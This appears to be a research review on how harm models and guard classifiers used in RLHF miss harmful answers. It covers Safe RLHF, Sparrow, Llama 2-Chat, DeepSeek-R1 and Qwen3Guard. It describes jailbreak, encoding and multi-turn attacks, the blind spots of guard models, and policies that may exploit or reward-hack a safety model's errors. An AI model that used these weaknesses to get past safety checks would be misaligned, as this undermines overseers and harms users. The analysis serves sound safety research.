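| | Harm model flags the harmful answer | Harm model accepts the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy usually refuses** | Training preserves the refusal | Training can erode the refusal, because a harmful answer may earn more reward |
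| **Policy usually gives the harmful answer** | Training can correct the policy, if such prompts occur in training | Missed harm, which training may reinforce |

The bottom right case, where both models fail, is the most dangerous, and it's probably more common than it would be if they failed independently. Safe RLHF used the same prompts to collect labelled answers for the cost model and to train the policy, so any kind of prompt missing from the cost model's training data was also missing from the policy's. A harm model trained on someone else's data would still have gaps, but they would be different ones.

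Wei and colleagues argue for *safety-capability parity*, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode an encoding can't flag harmful text written in it, and human labellers may also struggle with such text.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a small, fast classifier that decides whether a user's prompt is harmful. It caught all 100 harmful prompts in a common encoding when a preliminary step decoded them, and 7% without that step. The fix worked because the developers knew which encoding to expect. The test used prompts, not answers, but a harm model that scores answers would have the same difficulty with encoded ones.

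### The policy's answers change during training

A model's answers change during training even if the prompts stay the same. Dai and colleagues refitted the cost model before each round but kept it fixed during the round, so by the end it was scoring text from a policy that had changed since the refit.

Its test accuracy in each round was as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
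| Safe-or-unsafe labels correct | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Harm rankings correct | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

The rate of wrong labels more than tripled between the first two rounds, from 4.4% to 15.5%, while ranking accuracy hardly changed. The paper does not isolate the cause, because the second round introduced red-team prompts and answers from a newer policy at the same time. The proportion of harmful answers may also have changed, and the test probably became harder, since the red-team prompts had exposed weaknesses in the current model.

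Each of these figures is for a new cost model tested on data from its own round, so they don't measure how a fixed cost model performs as the policy changes. A fixed first-round model would presumably have done worse on later answers, but Dai and colleagues don't report that test.

Pooling the data did not obviously help. A single cost model trained on a balanced mix from all three rounds labelled 85.83% of its test answers correctly, while the three separate models averaged 88.7%. The test sets differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough.

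*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a safety judge's accuracy depends on the source of the answer. It compares the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models to HarmBench requests, with and without attacks. On a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to unmodified requests was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The chance that another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, so moving the cut-off would not make its verdicts reliable.

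The study's main result, that judges perform little better than chance, comes only from answers that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged. People judged 78% of those answers harmless. The test left out any harmful answers that the grader missed. The study therefore shows that judges are bad at separating harmful from harmless answers in difficult cases, but it can't provide a rate of missed harm. It focuses mainly on the opposite error, false alarms that make attacks look more successful than they are.

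### Accuracy can hide missed harm

Overall accuracy by itself is a poor measure of missed harm. If a quarter of the test answers in Safe RLHF's second round were harmful, an accuracy of 84.54% could mean that the model missed none of them or as many as 62%, depending on how the errors divided between misses and false alarms. The useful number is recall, the share of harmful items that a harm model flags.

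In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which presents a sibling dataset to BeaverTails, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) scored question-and-answer pairs with several existing tools that they had not trained on this data. The first version of Llama Guard had an accuracy of 78% but a recall of only 59%, while Llama Guard 2 had 88% and 87%. OpenAI's Moderation API, a general content filter, had an accuracy of 53% and a recall of 5%. It almost never flagged a harmless pair, and about half the pairs were harmless, so it was right about half the time even though it missed nearly all the harmful ones. The team's own model reached a recall of 94%, but it was tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

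Harm models miss some harms partly because they learn a fixed list of categories. ShieldGemma-9B learned four: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) report in *RSafe* that the model failed to flag a request for advice on living secretly in an abandoned lodge to avoid paying rent. The request fits the test set's criminal planning category, but none of the four that ShieldGemma-9B learned.

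*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest drop in accuracy on new prompts. Young tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he wrote for the study, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

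This comparison mixes harmful and harmless prompts in very different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard model that accepts almost everything would therefore appear to get much worse on the new prompts even if its recall stayed the same. Young's percentages are detailed enough to work out recall separately, although the new prompts allow only a range because he doesn't give separate results for the 10 harmless ones:

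| Guard model | Overall accuracy | Recall on public harmful prompts | Recall on new harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 81.0% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
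| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The three best guard models caught a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, even though its recall was about as low on the public prompts as on the new ones.

Young suggests that some guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, though he can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder or less clearly harmful. In one of his examples, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database, which could be attempted fraud or an ordinary question. A harm model that also scores the answer has more information, because it can check whether the answer reveals anything sensitive.

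Some of the errors would not arise in a cost model, because a cost model always returns a number. Young counted an output as wrong if his program couldn't find a verdict in it, and two of the guard models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Young's tests used only single prompts in English. He cites earlier work that found guard models less reliable in other languages.

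If a user spreads a harmful request over several turns, each question and answer may look harmless by itself. A cost model that scores only the latest pair would then miss the harm, even if it judged every pair correctly. Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) works with single question-and-answer pairs and lists longer conversations as future work.

Policies become less safe in longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models on two harmful objectives. The models mostly answered safely on the first turn, but the rate of safe answers fell as low as 15% on later turns. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese conversations about medicine, where the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Both studies measured policies, so they don't show how well harm models judge such conversations.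 But they suggest that a limit on average harm over single-turn prompts leaves out many of the situations where harm is most likely.

### Do larger or reasoning harm models generalise better?

The harm models in these studies are small, and better ones might handle unfamiliar text. The argument for parity partly supports this, since a harm model must at least be able to read what the policy writes. But Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone doesn't close the gap. A larger model gains new abilities from pretraining, and its safety training covers them only if somebody extends the data.

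Young found higher accuracy in the smaller versions of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters against 8 billion) and ShieldGemma (2 billion against 9 billion). The Llama Guard result mostly reflects a difference in strictness. The small version flagged 58% of harmful prompts and the large version 22%, but the small version also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the large one. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, their accuracies are almost equal, at 61% and 60%. The same calculation gives 70% and 64% for ShieldGemma, so its small version was better. Two pairs of models are too few to show that larger guard models are less accurate, but these results don't support the idea that they are more accurate.

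*When Style Breaks Safety* compared the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on answers to jailbreak prompts with those of GPT-4o, a much larger general model. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for Llama Guard and 0.86 for Qwen3Guard (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). So the poor results above don't carry over to every set of adversarial prompts. However, judges can agree on a wrong verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several requests on which its four judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people, and averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem.

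RSafe is the most direct test of whether reasoning helps. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of harm categories and instructions to reason step by step before deciding. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 public examples, rewarding correct verdicts in the required format. They also tested it on prompts from WildGuardTest, which were not in the training data.

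The paper reports accuracy and F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but not recall itself. Together the two still determine how many harmful prompts each model caught. If $E$ is the error rate, the harmful prompts caught, as a share of all prompts, come to

$$\frac{F_1 \cdot E}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

All the models were tested on the same prompts, so the ratio of these shares equals the ratio of the models' recalls. RSafe caught about 10% more harmful prompts than Llama Guard when the prompts were adversarial, but about 4% fewer when they were plain. When Zheng and colleagues gave RSafe the test's own harm categories, it caught 31% more than Llama Guard on adversarial prompts and 9% more on plain ones.

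This is a real improvement, but much of it comes from knowing the categories. Adding a category without retraining helps once a developer has identified a new kind of harm, but it doesn't help with harm that nobody has thought to list, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The results also don't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning. RSafe did considerably better than a version that doesn't reason on answers from familiar datasets, but the paper doesn't report that comparison for WildGuardTest.

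Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe as a filter on fixed data. They did not train a policy against it, so it's unknown whether reasoning would make a harm model's remaining errors harder for a policy to exploit.

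## Red-team results for Sparrow, Llama 2-Chat and Beaver

In 2022 and 2023, developers trained Sparrow, Llama 2-Chat and Beaver on separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and people attacked the resulting policies. All three systems are far weaker than current models and are mainly of historical interest, but their developers described the training in unusual detail.

None of the three headline failure rates comes with the harm model's scores for the failed answers, so the rates alone can't show whether the harm model missed the harm or the training objective tolerated it. Evidence for either explanation has to come from elsewhere in the same papers.

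### Sparrow's rule model

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions with the help of web search. It was built from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 23 short rules so that raters could check answers against one rule at a time instead of judging whether they were harmful in general. Some rules concern obvious harms, such as threats and stereotypes, while others forbid financial advice or claims to have feelings.

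The training data for the harm model came from attacks in which a paid participant read one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then marked whether the attempt had worked. Glaese and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla on these labels to get a *rule model*, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule at any point in a conversation. It can therefore detect harm that builds up over several turns, which a cost model that scores single question-and-answer pairs may miss. A separate preference model learned helpfulness from people's choices of the best of several replies.

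Sparrow combines the two kinds of score in two places. To answer a user, it samples eight replies and returns the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma(R - \bar{R}) \cdot \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $R$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{R}$ is the average preference score on validation data, and $r_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows the $i$-th of $n$ rules.

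The $n$-th root reduces the penalty for a single violation. Suppose the rule model gives a reply a 1% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the other 22. The rule part of the score is then $0.01^{1/23} \approx 0.82$, compared with 1 for a reply that follows every rule. Against a clean reply with an average preference score, the flagged reply wins if the preference model predicts that people would choose it more than 61% of the time. So Sparrow could return a reply that its rule model had correctly flagged, though this calculation from the formula doesn't show how often that happened.

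The reinforcement learning reward is the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, each rescaled to a similar spread. Here too, a high enough preference score can outweigh a detected violation.

### What Sparrow's 8% counts

Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations in which participants tried to make it do so. This figure is for the best version, which used reinforcement learning and chose among eight replies. Each participant targeted one of 18 rules and judged whether Sparrow broke it. Glaese and colleagues left out cases that participants marked as unsure.

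These attacks were more focused than ordinary red-teaming. In a separate test on the chatbot before training, people who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than people who looked for harm in general, even though the second group also had a list of the harm rules. But the 8% excludes conversations in which Sparrow broke only a rule that wasn't the target.

Glaese and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. Training on preference scores alone made the replies much more popular with raters but raised the rate of broken rules. Adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts lowered the rate, as did adding the rule model's score, and the version with both had the lowest rate. This is fairly direct evidence that optimising for preference increased harm and that the rule model's score counteracted the increase, but it doesn't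 explain the violations that remained.

Training did not reduce violations of five rules, which forbid stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- They collected less data on these rules, to protect raters from distressing material. The rule model may therefore have been less accurate on them, which would lead to missed harm.
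- Many of the people who rated preferences had never worked with the rules and may have picked rule-breaking replies without noticing. The preference model would then have rewarded the harm.
- Sparrow often found convincing web pages that supported medical or financial advice, or even stereotypes.

The team did not test these explanations against each other, and only the first one blames the rule model.

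A side experiment gives a rough idea of the rule model's accuracy. Glaese and colleagues trained a small version on 70% of a set of 538 conversations and tested it on the rest. It gave a randomly chosen rule-breaking conversation a higher violation score than a randomly chosen clean one 85% of the time. A classifier trained on the same conversations with only a general safe-or-unsafe label did so 77% of the time. Raters also agreed more often about specific rules than about harm in general. Sparrow's actual rule model learned from more data, so it was probably more accurate.

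When participants looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harm that no specific rule covered, such as dangerous information or misinformation. A rule model can't flag harm that no rule describes. But these conversations were with the chatbot before training, so 19 in 566 is not Sparrow's failure rate.

Social bias is also hard for a rule model to detect, because it may only become visible across many conversations. Glaese and colleagues measured it partly with ambiguous questions about people from different groups, where the right answer was "I don't know". On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always favouring the stereotype, the average score rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. They attribute much of the increase to the trained model saying "I don't know" less often. This fits the idea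 that pressure to be helpful can increase harm that the harm model doesn't measure, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the preference and rule scores.

### The gate in Llama 2-Chat

Touvron and colleagues trained the safety reward model for Llama 2-Chat mainly on answers to hostile prompts. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to produce unsafe answers, chose the safer of two answers, and labelled whether each was safe. The team added a term based on these labels to the ranking loss. With a cut-off of 0.5, this term raised the share of unsafe answers that the safety model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. Because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar answers, the team collected new comparisons every week and gathered answers from the latest policy before each round of tuning.

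In the last stage of training, the gate replaces the helpfulness score with the safety score if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15. At the 0.15 cut-off, the safety model had a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45 of every 100 unsafe test answers.

The safety model probably scored most of those 45 answers as unsafe, since the recall at a cut-off of 0.5 is 90.4%. The two recall figures probably describe the same model, because Touvron and colleagues report the same average ranking accuracy, 64.5%, with both. If so, about 35 of the 45 answers had safety scores between 0.15 and 0.5, which is on the unsafe side of the scale, and only about 10 scored as safe.

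Most of the gate's misses came from its low cut-off, since a cut-off of 0.5 would have stopped them with the same safety model. The higher cut-off would probably also have caused more false alarms, but Touvron and colleagues don't give the precision at 0.5, so it's unclear how many.

Two examples in the paper show how much depended on the risk tags. One answer explains how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and has a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. The other refuses to help a user cheat car buyers, and has a safety score of 0.95 and a helpfulness score of 0.20. If a single prompt had produced two answers with these scores, the gate would have passed on the following values:

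| | Explanation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt with a risk tag** | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| **Prompt without a tag** | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Training strongly favours the refusal if the prompt has the tag, but favours the explanation just as strongly if it doesn't, because a safety score of 0.21 is above the cut-off and has no further effect. Touvron and colleagues present the explanation as an answer their final models should avoid, though people may disagree about whether explaining a Ponzi scheme is harmful. Prompts that annotators wrote as attacks presumably had tags, so the gate was weakest when a harmful request looked innocent.

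### Red-teaming Llama 2-Chat

More than 350 people took part in red-teaming Llama 2-Chat, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. Some were experts in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. Touvron and colleagues measured how many prompts each person found per hour that drew a harmful answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. This rate measures how much effort an attack takes, and can't be converted into a share of harmful answers.

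On average, each new version also resisted 90% of the successful prompts from the previous red-teaming exercises. But the team used data from these exercises for training, so the new versions may partly have learned to refuse those particular prompts.

Testers reported that early versions of Llama 2-Chat often gave unsafe answers without noting any problem, while slightly later versions would call the content inappropriate and then provide it anyway. A safety score that rewards disapproving language could produce this later behaviour, but so could a policy that had only half learned to refuse. Touvron and colleagues don't report safety scores for these answers, so neither explanation is established. Testers also got unsafe answers by asking for songs and stories, or by wrapping a harmful request in positive and empowering language. The team reports that later versions improved on these weaknesses.

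Touvron and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat and other models on 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations, all adversarial. Three annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models. All the models tended to do worse in longer conversations. The team warns that the content standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat, since its developers had written them.

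Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations involving unqualified advice, such as medical or financial advice, partly because its answers sometimes lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". The wording of an answer in this category could therefore affect whether people counted it as safe. A safety model trained on similar judgements might learn to reward the disclaimer even when the advice is bad.

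Some of the other evidence of progress comes from the safety reward model's scores. As Touvron and colleagues added more safety data to training, the policy's lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared. This shows that training removed harm that the safety model could detect, but it can't reveal harm that the model missed, because a harmful answer with a high safety score would count as an improvement.

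The team checked whether the policy was exploiting errors in its reward models by comparing their scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public preference data. It found no divergence, and suggests that repeatedly updating its reward models may have helped. This is some evidence against widespread exploitation, but the team's reward models had also learned partly from public data, so the two sets of scores could share errors.

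### Beaver's fall from 53.08% to 2.45%

Researchers working with Dai and colleagues attacked the current version of Beaver before the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF. They added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original collection hadn't covered.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the models' answers directly, Beaver-v3 rated about 238 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

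The red-team prompts in the evaluation set came from attacks on earlier models, because red-teaming took place at the start of a round and Beaver-v3 was produced at the end of the last round. The 2.45% therefore doesn't measure how well Beaver-v3 would resist attacks adapted to it.

Beaver-v3's failure rate on the hardest prompts may also be much higher than its average, which is the only rate Dai and colleagues report. If red-team prompts made up a tenth of the evaluation set and caused all the harmful answers, Beaver-v3 would have failed on about 25% of those prompts.

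Beaver's 2.45% is not evidence that it was safer than Sparrow. Sparrow's 8% comes from whole conversations with people who were trying to make it break a particular rule, and some of those rules covered behaviour that Beaver's annotators might not have considered harmful.

Dai and colleagues collected most of the data needed to check whether the cost model had missed the remaining harm. They scored answers to the evaluation prompts with a cost model trained on data from all three rounds, and crowdworkers labelled answers to those prompts as safe or harmful. But the researchers published the scores and labels separately. In their plots, about half of Alpaca-7B's answers had a positive cost, close to the 53.08% that people judged harmful, but similar totals can hide errors on individual answers because misses and false alarms cancel out. Finding out how many of Beaver-v3's harmful answers had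 a negative cost would require matching the labels to the scores.

In one of the paper's experiments, Dai and colleagues changed the harm model. They trained a policy using the output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, an approach they associate with Sparrow. In GPT-4 evaluations, this policy's harmlessness improved much less than that of the policy trained with the Safe RLHF cost model, which learns from both labels and rankings. So the choice of harm model affected the result. But this doesn't show that the classifier missed more harm, because it may only have been worse at distinguishing slightly harmful answers from very harmful ones, which would have given the policy less guidance.

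## Red-team results for models of 2025

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and GPT-5 all learned from separate scores for helpfulness and harm, but none of their developers used a multiplier that changes during training, as Safe RLHF does. DeepSeek used only one of the two scores for each training prompt. Alibaba's Qwen team capped the reward of any answer that its harm model flagged, and OpenAI multiplied the scores together. All three models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so their developers also had to decide whether the harm model should score that reasoning.

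### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly to solve problems in mathematics, coding and science. Most of its reinforcement learning relied on fixed rules, such as checking a final answer against the known solution. DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

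The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. The earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear average preference. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It scores one answer at a time, including both the reasoning and the final answer. It is a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, and this kind of harm model gave weaker results than the Safe RLHF cost model in Dai and colleagues' comparison.

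Guo and colleagues put every general prompt in either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and gave each answer only the score for its prompt's set. The safety set had about 12,000 prompts. On those prompts helpfulness adds nothing to the reward, so a missed harmful answer can get a higher reward than a refusal only if the safety model scores it higher. On the other prompts the safety model isn't used, so a harmful answer keeps its full reward even if the safety model would have given it a low score. Llama 2's gate also depended on how developers had sorted the prompts, but it still applied the safety score to an untagged prompt when that score was very low.

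DeepSeek's learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, can make small scoring errors matter more. It samples 16 answers to a prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training favours that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 15 of 16 answers have equal rewards and the other has a higher reward, its advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10. If a safety model misses a harmful answer and scores it slightly above the others, training can therefore push the policy towards that answer as hard as if the score were far higher. This calculation leaves out the rewards for format and consistent language, which would reduce the effect of a very small lead.

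The team limited this phase to 400 steps because longer training on learned preferences could lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues plot a run in which the helpfulness model's score rose while the policy got worse at programming problems. They don't report a similar check on the safety model.

### DeepSeek's own safety tests

Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a bare refusal, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. For a second test, the team attached the questions to jailbreak instructions chosen at random from a collection of 2,232.

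DeepSeek's own online service has an external *risk-control system* as well. It compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of safety standards, and withdraws the answer if DeepSeek-V3 finds a violation. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it without such a system gets the unfiltered rates in this table:

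| | Ordinary questions: unsafe | Ordinary questions: refused | Jailbreaks: unsafe | Jailbreaks: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
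| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reflect any filters those companies apply, so they are more comparable to the DeepSeek rows with risk control than to those without it.

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about six in seven jailbreak prompts, far more than DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model. In an independent study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) also found R1 more prone to harmful output than DeepSeek-V3, and they used R1 to write jailbreaks that worked on other models. The two DeepSeek models differ in much of their later training, so neither comparison shows that R1's reward design caused the difference.

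The filter's results suggest that harm was less visible in answers to ordinary questions than in answers to jailbreaks. If R1 gave similar answers in both runs, the filter removed about 95% of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks, but only about 66% of those to ordinary questions. It removed relatively few safe answers, whose share on ordinary questions fell from 69.2% to 64.2%.

Guo and colleagues don't explain why the filter did better on jailbreaks. The review instructions warn about role-play and other manipulation. They also state that a disclaimer does not excuse harmful content, which should help with the responsible-sounding wording that misled some judges in earlier experiments. Some of the remaining 8.5% may be answers that no model reviewed, because a harmful question that contains none of the listed keywords never reaches DeepSeek-V3.

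A model that DeepSeek already had could therefore detect most of the harm in R1's jailbroken answers. We don't know whether R1's own safety model would have detected it, because Guo and colleagues don't report that model's scores for the failed answers. R1 may have failed because the safety model missed the harm, because the 12,000 safety prompts included too few jailbreaks, or because 400 steps weren't enough to change the policy.

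R1's reasoning was also a source of harm, even though the safety model had scored it in training. On HarmBench, without risk control, 58.0% of R1's final answers were graded safe, but only 35.0% were when the grader also saw the reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 did not refuse. The scores are therefore poor evidence about dangerous instructions, but the 23-point gap still suggests that testing only final answers can miss much of what a user sees.

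The team translated its ordinary questions into 50 languages, with smaller samples for the less common ones. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 got 74.2% of the possible points without risk control and 85.9% with it. Under the same scoring, the Chinese and English results in the table together give 73.7% without risk control and 86.0% with it, so on average R1 was about as safe across the 50 languages as in those two.

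Without the filter, R1 scored at least 60% in every language. Its reinforcement learning prompts were all in Chinese or English, so this is encouraging evidence that safety training can carry over to other languages. But the test used ordinary questions, and R1's worst results were on jailbreaks.

### Independent tests and the comparison with o3-mini

R1 did much better on simple public tests. On HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford, it scored 97.5% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, and 96.2% on prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100% and 99.7%. Judged by these tests alone, R1 was almost as safe as its competitors.

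Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues found a wider gap in *O3-MINI VS DEEPSEEK-R1* (2025). They used a program to write 1,260 unsafe prompts that combined 14 kinds of harm with six writing styles and five ways of persuading a model. A test version of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, gave 15 unsafe answers (1.19%), while DeepSeek-R1 gave 151 (11.98%).

However, a filter in OpenAI's system rejected 565 of the prompts, or 44.8%, apparently before they reached o3-mini. Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe. Of the 695 prompts that got through, 2.2% got an unsafe answer, but this isn't a fair estimate for o3-mini either, because the filter probably stopped many of the most obviously dangerous requests. The test compared OpenAI's whole system with a DeepSeek model that had no filter.

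Arrieta and colleagues had earlier run the same prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when OpenAI's system did not yet reject prompts in this way. Before any manual check, their automated evaluator flagged 59 answers from GPT-4 and 79 from GPT-4o, compared with 161 from the DeepSeek model. So without a filter on either side, the DeepSeek model still looks less safe, but by a factor of two or three instead of ten.

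A more serious problem for this question is that they tested the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model, which fitted on their hardware. Judging by its size, this is the smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama to imitate 800,000 examples produced with R1. Guo and colleagues used no reinforcement learning for these smaller models, so neither of the two reward models trained it directly. The 11.98% applies to a model that people run on their own machines, but it isn't a test of training on two scores.

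Both rates may also be too low. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and people checked only those it flagged as unsafe or uncertain, so the totals leave out any harm it missed. One of the unsafe answers that Arrieta and colleagues reprint condemns the request, lists ways to carry it out, and condemns it again. People caught that one, but a grader that gives too much weight to disapproving language could accept others like it.

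### The hybrid reward for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. The Qwen team used its guard model, Qwen3Guard, to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without written reasoning.

Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or *controversial*, the last for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on a developer's rules. The team trained pairs of classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe data, so that one was stricter than the other, and labeled examples controversial where the two disagreed. They also paired harmful requests in the training data with similarly worded harmless ones, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake, so that the guard model would not learn to react to the wording alone.

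The team first tried a reward based on harm alone. A response earned 1 if the guard model labelled both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing more than 95% of requests.

The *hybrid reward* adds a helpfulness model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2 and a penalty for refusing. If $H$ is the helpfulness score, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, H) & \text{if the guard model labels the reasoning or the answer unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, H) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

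A flagged answer can't score above −10, however helpful it is. It beats a refusal only if the helpfulness model scores the refusal below −10. This nearly eliminates the kind of harm that Safe RLHF tolerates. Controversial answers may be a gap, because the harm-only reward treats them as not safe, but the formula for the hybrid reward refers only to unsafe answers.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer at 3 and a refusal at −1, and the refusal penalty lowers the refusal's score to −5. If the guard model flags the harmful answer, the answer scores −10 and loses to the refusal. If the guard model misses the harm, the answer keeps its score of 3 and leads the refusal by 8 points, compared with 4 without the penalty. The penalty is meant to encourage safe, useful answers, but it favours missed harm over refusal just as strongly.

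The guard model makes mistakes, or at least disagrees with other people's labels. The 4-billion-parameter version used in this training had an F1 score of 86.6 on answers from BeaverTails but only 69.8 on answers from Safe RLHF, even with controversial content counted as unsafe. The Qwen team attributes much of the variation between test sets to differences in what their creators consider harmful.

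### Two judges of the same answers

To avoid grading the policy with the model that had trained it, the Qwen team used two other judges. One was WildGuard, and the other was Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. The table gives the share of answers that each judged safe, and the share that WildGuard classified as refusals:

| | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
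|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Without reasoning, harm-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Without reasoning, hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| With reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| With reasoning, harm-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| With reasoning, hybrid reward | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

The Qwen team's main claim is that safety rose from about 60% to over 97%, as measured by WildGuard. Safety also improved greatly when measured by Qwen3-235B, but that model rated 13.5% of the final policy's answers unsafe when the policy didn't use reasoning and 16.6% when it did, compared with 1.9% and 2.6% for WildGuard.

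The judges almost agreed about the policy that refused nearly everything, probably because refusals are easy to grade. They disagreed about the hybrid policy. It rarely refused, so they had to assess the content of most of its answers.

The judges' disagreements also changed with training. If Qwen3-235B flagged every answer that WildGuard flagged, plus some more, then before training WildGuard accepted about 33% of the answers that Qwen3-235B flagged when the model did not reason, and 27% when it did. After hybrid training, these shares rose to 86% and 84%. On this assumption, training removed most of the harm that both judges flagged, and most of the harm that remained was flagged only by Qwen3-235B, the larger judge.

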